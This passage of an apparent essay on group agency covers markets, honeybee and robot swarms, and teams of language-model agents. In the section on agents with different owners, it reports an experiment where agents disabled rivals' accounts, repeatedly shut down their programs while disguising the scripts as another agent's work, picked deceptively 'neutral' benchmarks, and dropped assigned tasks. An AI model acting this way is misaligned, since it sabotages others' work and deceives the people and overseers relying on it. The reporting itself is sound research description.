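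A market with the same total holdings can accept or refuse the same offer, depending on which traders own the goods. Soares gives an example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* with two traders, Alice and Bob. If *p* is the number of peppers a trader has and *m* the number of mushrooms, Alice's utility is in effect 2 log *p* + log *m*, and Bob's is log *p* + 2 log *m*. Suppose they own 100 of each between them and are offered 8 peppers for 10 mushrooms. If Alice owns almost everything, she will accept, because 2 log 1.08 + log 0.9 is positive. If Bob does, he will refuse, because log 1.08 + 2 log 0.9 is negative.

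Soares replies that the market could have preferences about who gets what, instead of about totals. Wentworth answers that it would still pass up certain gains. Suppose one trade would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although the two trades together would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob with as many mushrooms as before. Economists call preferences incomplete when, as here, neither option is better but the two are not equally good.

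According to Soares, competent traders would accept both trades rather than forgo the peppers, and Alice would give Bob a pepper so that each ended up with one more. Even if side payments were impossible, they could agree in advance to accept whichever offers came, as long as both expected to gain overall. Wentworth calls this "something of an update" in the dialogue and later changed his mind about the argument, though he points out that participants in real markets coordinate poorly.

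This exchange suggests that, to become an agent, a market would need a decision procedure that binds its participants. To share the gains, Alice and Bob have to agree on what is fair and keep to the agreement even when a particular trade hurts one of them. Ordinary buyers and sellers have no such agreement. Several hundred trading agents that did would be more like a cartel or a partnership than a market. The ban on exploitation does not by itself create a binding procedure, since A and B meet it without a common plan.

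### When one buyer is a good enough model

Under some conditions, a group's purchases do match those of one rational consumer. According to Kirman, this happens if everyone has the same tastes and divides a budget in the same proportions at any level of wealth. Tastes may also differ if everyone's share of total income is fixed regardless of prices. He considers both conditions implausible. Jackson and Yariv find that several common classes of utility functions, including logarithmic ones like Alice's and Bob's, do not allow a representative agent.

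Some real data are consistent with treating a market as an agent. In *Assessing Misspecification and Aggregation for Structured Preferences*, Allen and Rehbeck (2019) tested a model in which a shopper's wealth does not affect how much of each good she buys. In data from shop scanners, every shopper violated the model, but the researchers could not rule out that the shoppers' combined purchases matched those of a single shopper who satisfied it. They also proved that combining shoppers cannot make this model fit worse, so a good fit for the total is weak evidence that the shoppers have a preference as a group.

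The model's attitudes may not resemble anyone's either. *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences* shows that an economy in which everyone likes risk can behave as if it disliked risk.

A company that rents out computing time could reasonably treat several hundred trading agents as one buyer when estimating the effect of a small price rise. But it would need a new model if a few owners went bankrupt and others took over their business. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as a group that may seem to be a collective agent although its members have different objectives. Their test would have to include interventions on wealth as well as prices. Even a market that passed might be like the puppet controlled from Mars, with all the planning done elsewhere, by the traders.

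### Does the platform run the market?

Many markets have an operator with goals of its own. The company behind an online marketplace may set the fees, rank the sellers and aim for a certain volume of sales. If sales fall short, it can look for the cause and change the ranking. The operator is as good a candidate for group agency as the ferry company.

A market's operator can have a large effect on the traders without giving them orders. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which 100 AI customers dealt with 300 AI businesses. In one version, customers looked for restaurants with particular dishes and features. When the marketplace gave each customer the three best matches, the best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers. When customers used an ordinary search function instead, showing them 100 results rather than three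 reduced their total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Customers also tended to accept the first offer, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones.

A market's operator may also have purposes that none of the traders share. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of the company's staff in four parallel markets, two of which mixed a stronger model with a weaker one. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports 186 deals worth over $4,000. Only the deals in one market determined who would exchange what, and Anthropic did not tell the participants this. Anthropic planned to compare the models, while the agents were haggling over the goods.

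The operator's goals do not make the market an agent. Suppose a platform hosted the stalled GPT-5.4 market, noticed that few traders were reaching a deal, and required every new offer to improve on the last by at least ten cents. The platform, not the market, would then be correcting the failure, in pursuit of its own sales target. The traders would have no part in that decision and would keep making their own plans under the new rule. If they jointly owned the platform and elected its board, they would also be members of a group agent, though each would still buy and sell for its own benefit.

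The case changes if the platform takes over the traders' decisions as well. A taxi platform might set every fare, assign every passenger and penalise drivers who refuse. The drivers would then carry out the company's plan for moving passengers around the city, much as the ferry company's captains carry out its timetable, and little of the market between drivers and passengers would remain.

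## Can a swarm without a centre be an agent?

A swarm, like a market, has no central controller, but its members often work towards one result instead of separate goals. A honeybee swarm, for example, can find several possible homes and move into the best one without a leader or a vote.

### Flocks and trails

A flock needs very little coordination, as Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, showed with simulated birds called boids. Each boid follows three rules, and the earlier ones take precedence:

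- do not collide with nearby boids;
- fly at their speed and in their direction;
- stay close to them.

A boid senses only the positions and velocities of the boids around it. When one veers left, its neighbours turn too, and the turn spreads. No boid represents the flock's shape or route, although the flock gives a "strong impression of intentional, centralized control". If some boids disappear, the others close the gap, because the rules apply to whichever neighbours remain. Real flocks and schools may work similarly. Reynolds mentions schools of herring that stretch for 17 miles and contain millions of fish, far more than any one fish could keep track of.

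The boids are also a software swarm, and unlike some AI products called swarms, they have no orchestrator. Reynolds programmed each boid as an independent process that steers itself.

Agents can also coordinate through marks they leave in their surroundings. An ant that finds good food lays a scent trail on her way home. Other ants follow it and add more scent, while the trail to a poorer source fades. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (2011) points out that a colony can choose between feeding sites in this way without any ant visiting more than one. Heap-building robots can use the objects they move as marks. If each robot picks up isolated objects and drops them beside others, every object it drops makes it more likely that robots will drop others there.

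### How honeybees choose a home

In late spring or early summer, a queen and about half of her workers may leave their hive and cluster on a branch. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described in American Scientist in 2006 what happens next. Several hundred scouts search for a hollow tree or similar cavity, while thousands of other bees wait. One swarm considered 11 sites during 16 hours of dancing over three days. The process has five main steps:

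1. A scout inspects a cavity, flies back and performs a waggle dance that indicates its direction and distance. She repeats the dance more times for a better site.
2. Other scouts follow the dance and inspect the site themselves. They dance for it only if they also find it good enough.
3. Each scout returns to her site several times, but shortens her dance by about 15 circuits after each trip and eventually stops.
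4. Scouts from rival sites butt the dancers with their heads and give a brief vibration, called a stop signal, which makes them more likely to stop dancing.
5. When about 15 scouts are present at one site, which means that some 150 are visiting it in all, they return and make a piping signal. The waiting bees warm up their flight muscles and the swarm takes off.

Shortening the dances magnifies differences between sites. A scout who starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, and one who starts with 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total.

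Seeley and five co-authors (2011) studied the stop signals by offering two swarms a choice of identical nest boxes and painting each box's scouts a different colour. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from the rival box's scouts and 24 from scouts for their own box. After the choice, scouts signalled to dancers for both boxes alike, which ended the dancing.

*A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (2015) adapts this process for artificial agents. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to sites A and B, and *u* the share that is uncommitted. Then:

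d*a*/d*t* = γ*u* − α*a* + ρ*au* − σ*ab*

The four terms stand for scouts who discover site A on their own, abandon it, join it after following a dance, and give it up because of stop signals from B's scouts. The equation for *b* has the same form. If the sites are equally good, subtracting one equation from the other gives:

d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = (ρ*u* − α)(*a* − *b*)

A small lead therefore grows only if ρ*u* is greater than α. Without stop signals, the swarm settles into a tie in which ρ*u* is less than α, so any lead shrinks. Stop signals take equal numbers of scouts from both sites, but they also increase *u*, the pool from which the leading side can recruit faster. In the model that Seeley and his co-authors analysed, stop signals break the tie if they are frequent enough, and the swarm picks one of the two equal sites at random.

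Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose between unequal nest sites. They worked on an almost treeless island, where the bees had few natural cavities to choose instead, and offered each swarm one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes. Bees prefer the larger size, and four of the five swarms chose the 40-litre box.

Another experiment on the island, which American Scientist also describes, showed what triggers the move. The researchers put five identical good boxes side by side, so the scouts spread out among them. Swarms took an average of 442 minutes to take off, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box. The dancers had one location to advertise in both cases, so the scouts must have been waiting for enough bees at a single box, not for the dancers to agree.

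### Where are the estimate and the decision?

A honeybee swarm can choose the best nest site without any single bee knowing which site that is. In *Sensory coding of nest site value in honeybee* (2008), Seeley and Visscher followed 78 marked scouts from a 40-litre box and a 15-litre box. Each scout visited only one box, so none could compare them. Scouts from the larger box, which was the better site, averaged 89 dance circuits and those from the smaller box averaged 29. Individuals varied widely, though, and a fifth of the scouts from the larger box never danced.

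The swarm's estimate was much more reliable than any one scout's report. When the researchers drew one scout from each box at random, the one from the larger box had danced more in 81% of cases. When they compared groups of six, the group from the larger box had danced more in all 40 comparisons. The swarm's estimate of a site is thus the total amount of dancing for it, and then the number of scouts who gather there. The decision is made at the site, when the scouts reach a quorum, and the piping communicates it to bees that have never been there.

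This arrangement also protects the swarm against losing members. If a few scouts die late in the process, the totals barely change. Early on, though, a site may depend on one bee. Scouts that discovered a site danced after their first visit 86% of the time, compared with 55% for later visitors, so a new site is less likely to be forgotten. Even so, the only swarm that chose a 15-litre box over the 40-litre one did so because neither of the two scouts that found the larger box danced for it.

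A functionalist can plausibly treat the build-up of scouts at a site as the swarm's belief about that site, because it rises with the site's quality and, together with the swarm's other states, causes the swarm to move. *Swarm cognition in honey bees* (Passino, Seeley and Visscher 2008) compares the swarm with a vertebrate brain, which also processes information in parallel and spreads its memory over many parts. The comparison is helpful because a brain can reach a decision without any single neuron representing it, but the case for a belief depends on what the build-up does, not on its resemblance to a brain.

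The swarm's goal is harder to locate, since each scout has her own preference for roomy cavities with small entrances. But the search for a home continues even as scouts come and go and the leading site changes. Sometimes a swarm takes off while scouts are still dancing strongly for two sites. It cannot fly away while divided, so it settles again and the scouts resume their contest. The failed flight reveals the contradiction without any bee having to notice it, as a director might at a board meeting, and so gives the swarm a crude way of restoring rational unity.

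The bees' simple rules combine hundreds of inspections into a choice that no scout could make alone. Huebner excludes groups whose members follow simple rules, which might rule out the swarm, but his example was a traffic jam, which does not gather evidence.

### Robots that build and choose

Kilobots are cheap robots, a few centimetres across, that move on vibrating legs and exchange messages with their neighbours. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein and colleagues at Harvard had 1,024 of them assemble into shapes such as a star. Each robot carried a picture of the target shape but had no view of the whole group, and it worked out its own position from its distance to others. It crawled around the edge of the group until it reached a free place inside the shape, and stopped there.

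*Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) reanalyses an older experiment in which 100 Kilobots chose between two identical sites. It measures agreement by subtracting one site's supporters from the other's and dividing by the total number of supporters. If 60 robots favour site A and 20 favour site B, agreement is 40/80 = 0.5. Agreement stayed near zero for a long time before most of the robots converged on one site.

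Researchers have since adapted the bees' stop signals for robots. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) reports that a swarm using this method can agree on the best option even if only a slight majority of its members sense the environment correctly.

Agreement can become a problem when the world changes. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues, 2026) describes "lock-in", a state in which no new observation can reverse a swarm's decision. The researchers simulated five wheeled robots that had to decide whether a one-metre square had more black tiles or white ones, and reversed the proportions halfway through each 20-minute run.

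Each robot senses the colour of one tile at a time and shares its readings with the others. It keeps an estimate of the proportion of white tiles and commits to a colour once it calculates a 95% probability that the colour is in the majority. It also adds up how far recent readings depart from its estimate. If the sum passes a threshold, the robot discards the estimate and starts again.

When the share of white tiles fell from 70% to 30%, the robots detected every change, after 20 seconds on average. An earlier method took 93 seconds. When the share fell only from 55% to 45%, the robots missed 12% of the changes. About a third of all alarms were false for the larger change, and almost half were false for the smaller one.

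Each of these robots is more capable than a scout, which makes the swarm a weaker candidate for agency. No robot holds a map of the tiles, but each one estimates the proportion for the whole floor and reaches its own decision. One robot could do the entire job more slowly, so the swarm looks more like five agents pooling their evidence than a single agent. Siemensma and colleagues did not remove any robots during a run, but the design suggests that if they had, the others would have kept their estimates and received fewer readings.

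### Do swarms have needs of their own?

Enactivists would ask whether anything matters to the swarm itself. Stapleton and Froese allow that a flock may have individuality, because it holds together whether or not anyone is watching. It probably also has interactional asymmetry, since it moves itself and is not just blown about. But they cannot see how it could have norms of its own. A flock exists exactly when its members follow Reynolds's three rules. It cannot be doing badly and change its behaviour to do better, because changing the rules would end it.

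This argument works better for simulated boids than for real birds. If starlings fly closer together when a hawk appears, the flock can adjust and remain a flock, although each bird may be protecting only itself. The predictive test does not depend on whether the group has needs. Jørgensen and colleagues give a school of fish avoiding a predator as an example of a leaderless group that people might see as one agent. To apply their test, we would have to check whether a model of a single predator-avoiding agent still predicted the school's movements when someone blocked the school's escape route or changed how the predator hunted.

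Insect colonies come closer to meeting the enactivist conditions. A colony's food supply, temperature and the threats it faces are conditions of the whole group, and its members respond to them in ways that keep the colony alive. Bees shiver to warm the nest and fan their wings to cool it. Guards keep out insects from other colonies, and defenders die to repel intruders. The choice of home also affects a colony's survival. Seeley found that colonies in 40-litre hives had a 74% chance of surviving the winter, compared with 28% in 15-litre hives. Stapleton and Froese still consider a colony less integrated than an animal's body, because an ant colony can move only if every ant makes the journey.

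The heap-building robots do much worse by this standard. Their designer chose the task, engineers charge their batteries, and the swarm is no worse off if the objects stay scattered. If the designer added a charging station and a rule that sent more robots to it when their average charge was low, the swarm would regulate something it needs, as a colony regulates its food. That would be true even though the designer also wrote that rule, but the heap would still not benefit the swarm.

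For a functionalist, it does not matter that the goal came from a designer, just as it did not matter for the tidying robot. But the swarm may not have the goal at all. If someone built a wall across the floor, the robots would make one heap on each side and carry on as before. Nothing in the swarm would register that there should be only one heap, so the single heap was the designer's goal, and the robots' rules usually produced it. If the robots responded to a second heap by looking for a way around the wall, we would have reason to ascribe the goal to the swarm.

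### Revising a decision or settling into a pattern

Changing the evidence while leaving a swarm's members alone is a better way to test whether the swarm can revise a decision. Scattering the members will not show this, because boids regroup after a disturbance without having decided anything.

Seeley and Buhrman made one option worse while a swarm was choosing between two boxes. By early afternoon, nine bees were visible at the 40-litre box and only one or two at the 15-litre box. They then enlarged the entrance of the favoured box from 15 to 60 square centimetres, because bees dislike large entrances. The number of scouts there fell sharply and the number at the other box rose. Within an hour the swarm took off towards the smaller box. Two more swarms switched in the same way.

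Once the dances for the larger box stopped, the dances for the smaller box had no competition and attracted more recruits. The scouts at the smaller box did not need to know that the larger one had got worse. A change at one site altered the behaviour of bees that had never been there, in a way that helped the swarm's search for a home.

A swarm that responds to evidence should also keep its decision when a change is irrelevant to its goal. In some trials, Siemensma and colleagues kept 56% of the tiles white but arranged the colours in larger patches. The tile-reading robots became less accurate, probably because they mistook long stretches of one colour for a change in the proportions. They did better when they could detect such stretches and travel further between readings.

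The bees in the two-box experiment had not yet reached a quorum at the larger box, so they reversed a strong leaning rather than a finished decision. A stricter test would be to spoil the chosen box after piping had begun, when stop signals are ending the dances for every site. The swarm might then fly to the spoiled box anyway. If the bees refused to move in and the scouts began to search again, the swarm would still have revised its decision, but only after a wasted flight.

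## How do teams of language-model agents hold goals, beliefs and plans?

In a team of language-model agents, whatever corresponds to a goal, a belief or a plan is mostly text that a developer can read, whereas researchers have to count dances and scouts to learn how a bee swarm rates a nest site. Some of this text is in the context of a single running instance and disappears when that instance stops. Some is in files that several instances read, and stays there until someone deletes it. The models' weights usually do not change during the work.

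Developers build such teams in about six ways, and many products combine several of them.

| Type | Where the goal is | Who can change it | What happens to conflicting findings | Who decides | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples with a vote | The same prompt in every context | The user or developer | A program counts the answers and ignores the reasons | The program | The answer |
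| Fixed pipeline | Separate instructions for each role | The developer | A later role may notice them | The last role | The output |
| Debate or group chat | The opening prompt | The user or developer | The agents argue | A vote or a judge | The transcript, if someone saves it |
| Orchestrator with subagents | The user's request and the orchestrator's plan | The user; the orchestrator can change the subtasks | The orchestrator compares reports | The orchestrator | The result and any saved plan |
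| Long-running team | A common prompt, a task list and tests | The developer; the agents choose or add tasks | Tests and merges expose some of them | Each agent, within what the tests allow | The repository and notes |
| Open network | Each agent's own instructions | Each owner | The agents negotiate, or the conflict remains | Nobody decides for the whole | Each owner's records and any agreements |

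### Votes, pipelines and conversations

A voting ensemble has no shared state and no plan. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy is a related commercial system in which several agents work on the same task in parallel, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025).

Voting helps only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time, but if they always make the same errors, the majority is also right 60% of the time. Copies of one model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their first branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a job queue all tried to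 get their jobs through by sending requests repeatedly, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

A fixed pipeline gives its members different instructions, so they do different things. In 2023, MetaGPT popularized teams with fixed roles, and AutoGen popularized teams that converse. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a more flexible design for handling security alerts. One agent sorts the alerts by type and severity, others investigate suspicious network traffic or stolen passwords, and a last one decides how to respond. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of message it can handle, so developers can add a role without rebuilding the rest. But if the router drops an alert, the system carries on without reporting an error.

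Developers often add a verifier that can reject work and send it back with reasons, so that an earlier stage can correct it. How well this works depends on how well the standard is specified. A verifier told only to check that the output is good will approve almost anything.

In a debate, the agents read one another's answers for two or three rounds, and the transcript is their shared state. A group chat can last much longer. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich (2026) reports on the AI Village as an outside observer. The Village's 27 agents work eight hours a day with memory files, a group chat, email and shared documents. They pursue a common goal, such as reducing global poverty, for one to three weeks before starting the next. Every few weeks they can choose individual goals instead, and one agent chose to build a bot that fetches NASA's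 picture of the day.

### One research request from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes an orchestrated team in enough detail to trace a request through it. The design dates from 2025, but Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) still cites it as an example of how the company uses subagents. Suppose a user asks which ferry routes in northern Europe have switched to electric ships and what the change cost.

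1. The request enters the context of a lead agent, the orchestrator.
2. The lead agent works out an approach and writes its plan to Memory, a store outside its context. If the context grows beyond 200,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the system cuts it short, and the plan must not be lost.
3. The lead agent writes a brief for each subagent. As the software developer Simon Willison quotes from Anthropic's account, the brief needs an objective, a format for the answer, and guidance on tools and sources. One subagent might get Norway and another Denmark.
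4. Each subagent searches the web, reads the results into its own context, judges them and searches again.
5. Each subagent returns its findings to the lead agent. It may have used tens of thousands of tokens, but its summary typically has only 1,000 to 2,000, according to the guide *Anthropic Context Engineering*.
6. The lead agent reads the summaries, and reads the plan back from Memory when it needs to. It then combines the findings and decides whether more research is necessary, as Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026) relates. If so, it writes new briefs and the cycle repeats.
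7. The lead agent drafts the report.
8. A citation agent reads both the draft and the original documents, and matches claims to sources. The AI Engineer, in *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, explains that the lead agent would otherwise have to reconstruct the citations from summaries of summaries.
9. The user receives the report with its citations.

If two subagents find different costs for the same route, neither has the other's figure. Only the lead agent can detect the conflict, and only if both summaries mention the cost. The citation agent may find that the draft misquotes a document, but its job is to check claims against sources, not to choose between sources that disagree.

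When one subagent's discovery matters to another, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the information on. In a team that reviews code, for example, a subagent looking for security flaws may find one that affects the subagent assessing the program's overall design. Anthropic warns that several such handoffs often lose critical details. Adding layers of agents makes it harder to recognise these connections and pass them on. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes an orchestrator that talks only to two "feature leads", each of which starts its own specialists. This keeps the orchestrator's context short because it never sees the specialists' work.

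The rules for dividing a task come from the lead agent's prompt, which the developers write. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for a simple query, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and let agents distract one another with updates. Anthropic corrected these problems mainly by rewriting the prompts. Although the lead agent could change its plan during a run, it was the developers who changed how it planned.

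### Sixteen agents and one repository

A long-running team has to keep its plans where agents that start later can find them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system's kernel.

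Each agent worked on its own copy of a shared repository, with no orchestrator and no channel for messages. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file with the task's name in a common folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that synchronised the copies made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its claim. A new session then started with an empty context, so it had to learn the state of the project from the code, the instructions and the progress notes that earlier sessions had left. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

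Every session received a prompt stating the overall goal, but the tests determined what counted as progress. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because agents with faulty tests will solve the wrong problem. An agent that deleted a failing test would change what the team was working towards, even if the prompt stayed the same.

This arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. It failed on the Linux kernel, which was one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Nothing in the repository led them to divide the work differently. Carlini solved the problem by using an established compiler for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. Different agents could then find bugs in different files.

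Other long-running teams have more ways of coordinating. According to Osmani, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental team feature in which agents share a list of tasks that shows which depend on which, message each other directly, and put locks on files. Some teams also have a coordinator that assigns tasks to workers and reuses the same workers across tasks, so that each becomes familiar with its part of the program.

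More recent models merge more of their work in such settings, but not always because they coordinate better. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, with a forum and a shared repository. It calls these groups swarms, although the agents did not interact only locally, since all of them could read the forum. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the common code but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad.

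### When the agents have different owners

In an open network, each agent's goal comes from a different person or company. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects agents to negotiate prices, make bookings and select job applicants for their owners, mostly without a person watching. He thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Two platforms might then hold matching records of a booking but have no common procedure for resolving a disagreement about it.

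Anthropic has tested what agents do when their instructions conflict in this way. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and the instructions didn't mention the other agents. The agents soon came to see one another as saboteurs. They disabled rivals' accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, sometimes disguising the scripts as another agent's work. The company ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

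Some of the Mythos 5 agents invented a decision procedure, agreeing to measure how well the program ran in each language and let the winner keep the code. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and it won. The losers accepted the result and gave up their assigned tasks. The agents had therefore changed which goals the group pursued, although those goals came from three separate instructions, none of which allowed for a contest.

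### Are many of these systems just ways of pooling answers?

Computer scientists had studied multi-agent systems for decades before anyone built them from language models. In a NeurIPS position paper, *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the new systems are called multi-agent but lack the autonomy, social interaction and structured environments that the term implies.

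An intelligent agent, by the older field's standard, reacts to its surroundings, takes the initiative, and deals with other agents by working out what they want, bargaining with them or enlisting their help. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language-model agents do the first two. But developers mostly train the models one at a time to answer users, and then get them to cooperate by writing roles into prompts, adding an orchestrator or feeding one model's output to the next, so the agents interact as the developers specified. La Malfa and colleagues also cite a survey by Cemri and colleagues in which 37% of failures came from misalignment or poor coordination between agents.

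They base their complaint about environments on a review of about 110 papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the systems in those papers worked in text-based settings designed for language models. Earlier multi-agent researchers designed the environment first and let any kind of agent enter it. These researchers also expected agents to act at different times and handle messages that arrived while they were busy, whereas language-model agents usually take turns or work in parallel without interacting.

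La Malfa and colleagues think a system may reduce to a majority vote when its members' roles all serve a single measure, such as accuracy. They summarize this on a conference slide as "Ensembles, Not Systems". The description fits a voting ensemble exactly and many debates fairly well. It fits Carlini's team less well, because those agents worked at their own pace in a repository built with tools that human programmers use, and one agent's changes altered what the others had to do next. It also fits the truces between Mythos 5 agents less well, because they involved bargaining that no developer had scripted. But pooling answers has often produced better results than conversation, and in those cases it is not a failure.

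### Facts that never reach the group

A group can hold all the evidence for the right answer and still choose the wrong one. Psychologists test this with "hidden profile" tasks. Suppose four agents are choosing between two ships. All of them know that the first is cheaper and newer, and each knows of a different fault in it. The second ship is better, but an agent can tell only after hearing about all the faults.

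Anthropic gave tasks like this to groups of four agents, who discussed each task and then voted, with 400 runs for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The models could evidently reason from the evidence, so the failures came from the discussion. As in human groups, members tended not to mention facts that only they knew, or did not press them once the others seemed to agree.

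In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 65 such tasks and found that the form of the messages makes a large difference. They compared groups of four agents running Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with sets of independent agents that used the same number of tokens. For example, a group that used as many tokens as eight agents working alone would be compared with eight independent agents, each given one member's share of the facts. The last column of the table shows how often at least one of the independent agents was right, which is the highest score that any method of choosing among their answers could reach.

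| What members exchange | Group correct | Independent agents at equal cost | At least one of them correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84% | 11.1 | 73% |
| Everyone's facts, attached to a shared record | 88% | 7.9 | 69% |
| Only their own private facts | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |

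The groups that passed on bare facts did best and used the fewest resources. In the debates, members drew conclusions from the few facts they had, and others adopted those conclusions in place of the facts they lacked. Comments attached to the shared record could mislead even an agent that could see every fact. A fully informed agent was right 94% of the time, and four partly informed agents with the same budget did slightly better when they shared bare facts.

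### Teams and independent agents at equal cost

Conversation helps much less when every member already has all the information. He and colleagues tested a debate, a shared message board and a coordinator with subagents on six sets of problems, using a smaller Qwen model. None of the three beat a majority vote that used the same amount of compute. A larger model that chose among the members' answers did beat the vote wherever they tried it, but this added a better judge, not just more discussion. Ferreira (2026) got a similar result with much smaller models in *Cognitive Cells*, where debate, a shared board and agents revising one another's answers in turn did no better than voting with the same compute.

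Comparisons between teams and single agents can be misleading if they ignore cost, because teams use much more text. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic also found, in several companies' products, that one agent that could load instructions when needed often did better work than a set of subagents, faster and more cheaply. Some of those companies had modelled their subagents on the organisation chart, with one for every department.

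In a search for security flaws in 15 software projects, a team of 45 agents sharing a forum found 266, while independent agents found 21. The team used only about four times as many tokens, but Anthropic had confined the independent agents to each project's core code, and about half of the team's discoveries were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the team had searched in different places as well as searching more.

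Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, report bigger gains on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Independent agents running GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35%, and a team of four solved 57%. A third system solved 78% by exploring alternative lines of attack and having a team check each promising answer. The difference between 57% and 78% is only five problems, and the comparison shows the value of organisation only to the extent that the systems had similar budgets. Still, the third system's design addresses a known weakness of agents that collaborate from the start, which tend to settle on one idea too early.

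A clear division of work helps when no agent can read everything. In one test by He and colleagues, the answer was scattered over a large collection of documents. Four agents left to organise themselves opened many of the same documents and succeeded 20% of the time. When the researchers had three agents read different parts and a fourth combine their findings, the success rate rose to 93% at slightly lower cost.

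Agents can sometimes work out such an arrangement for themselves. In another test, each of four agents could read only one message but could give that right to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent became a hub, collecting enough rights to read every fact while the others waited for its answer. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%. But the group then used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, because about two thirds of its tokens went on negotiating and waiting. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3.8-27B regularly formed hubs. When the same model first wrote instructions for organising its group, it described a hub straight away, and groups given those instructions used less than half as many tokens.

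He and colleagues also trained some of what a group had learned into the model's weights. They trained new versions of the model on the group's output, keeping only what an automatic check accepted. Four rounds of this raised the group's success rate on a set of planning puzzles from 61% to 95%, and single agents improved too. In debates where the facts were split among the agents, the first round of training left the smaller Qwen agents no more accurate alone, but their group did better, apparently because they had learned how to tell one another what they knew.

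## Which teams of AI agents meet the conditions?

The conditions for agency apply to machines as well as to people. List goes further and treats group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence. On this view, a company is an artificial intelligence made up of people.

### A company as an artificial intelligence

List follows the functionalists and describes three kinds of hardware that can support an agent: biological in animals, electronic in robots, and social in firms and states. Rohit Parikh had already used the term "social software" for voting systems and other institutions in which people in effect carry out a computation.

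A team of AI agents combines two of these kinds, since its organisation is social and its members are electronic. List also points out that a company's attitudes depend on what the people who make it up think and do, whereas people only design and operate an AI system, so its attitudes need not depend on any person's in the same way. Agents make up an AI team and developers design it, so to find out whether the team has attitudes of its own, we have to compare it with its agents and also with its developers and users.

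*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's theory to future AI agents with general, human-level abilities. It suggests that they could form group agents such as fully automated corporations, either by design or through a market in AI services. It argues that if specialised agents are more efficient, they will need to coordinate, and that group agency "may easily emerge" from this. But the need to coordinate is not enough to support that conclusion, because Hayek's soup company and jam maker are specialised and coordinate through prices without forming a group agent.

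*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes a group's emergent capabilities from its emergent goals, and holds that the group's goals supervene on its members' goals. This seems too narrow, because a team's goals can also depend on its procedure, as they did for the three reviewers.

Many AI teams also work inside a company. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses groups made up of both people and AI agents. The ferry company would be such a group if AI agents helped plan its timetable. Like most accounts offices, a team of AI agents in its software department could then be part of a group agent without being one itself.

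### Six types of team

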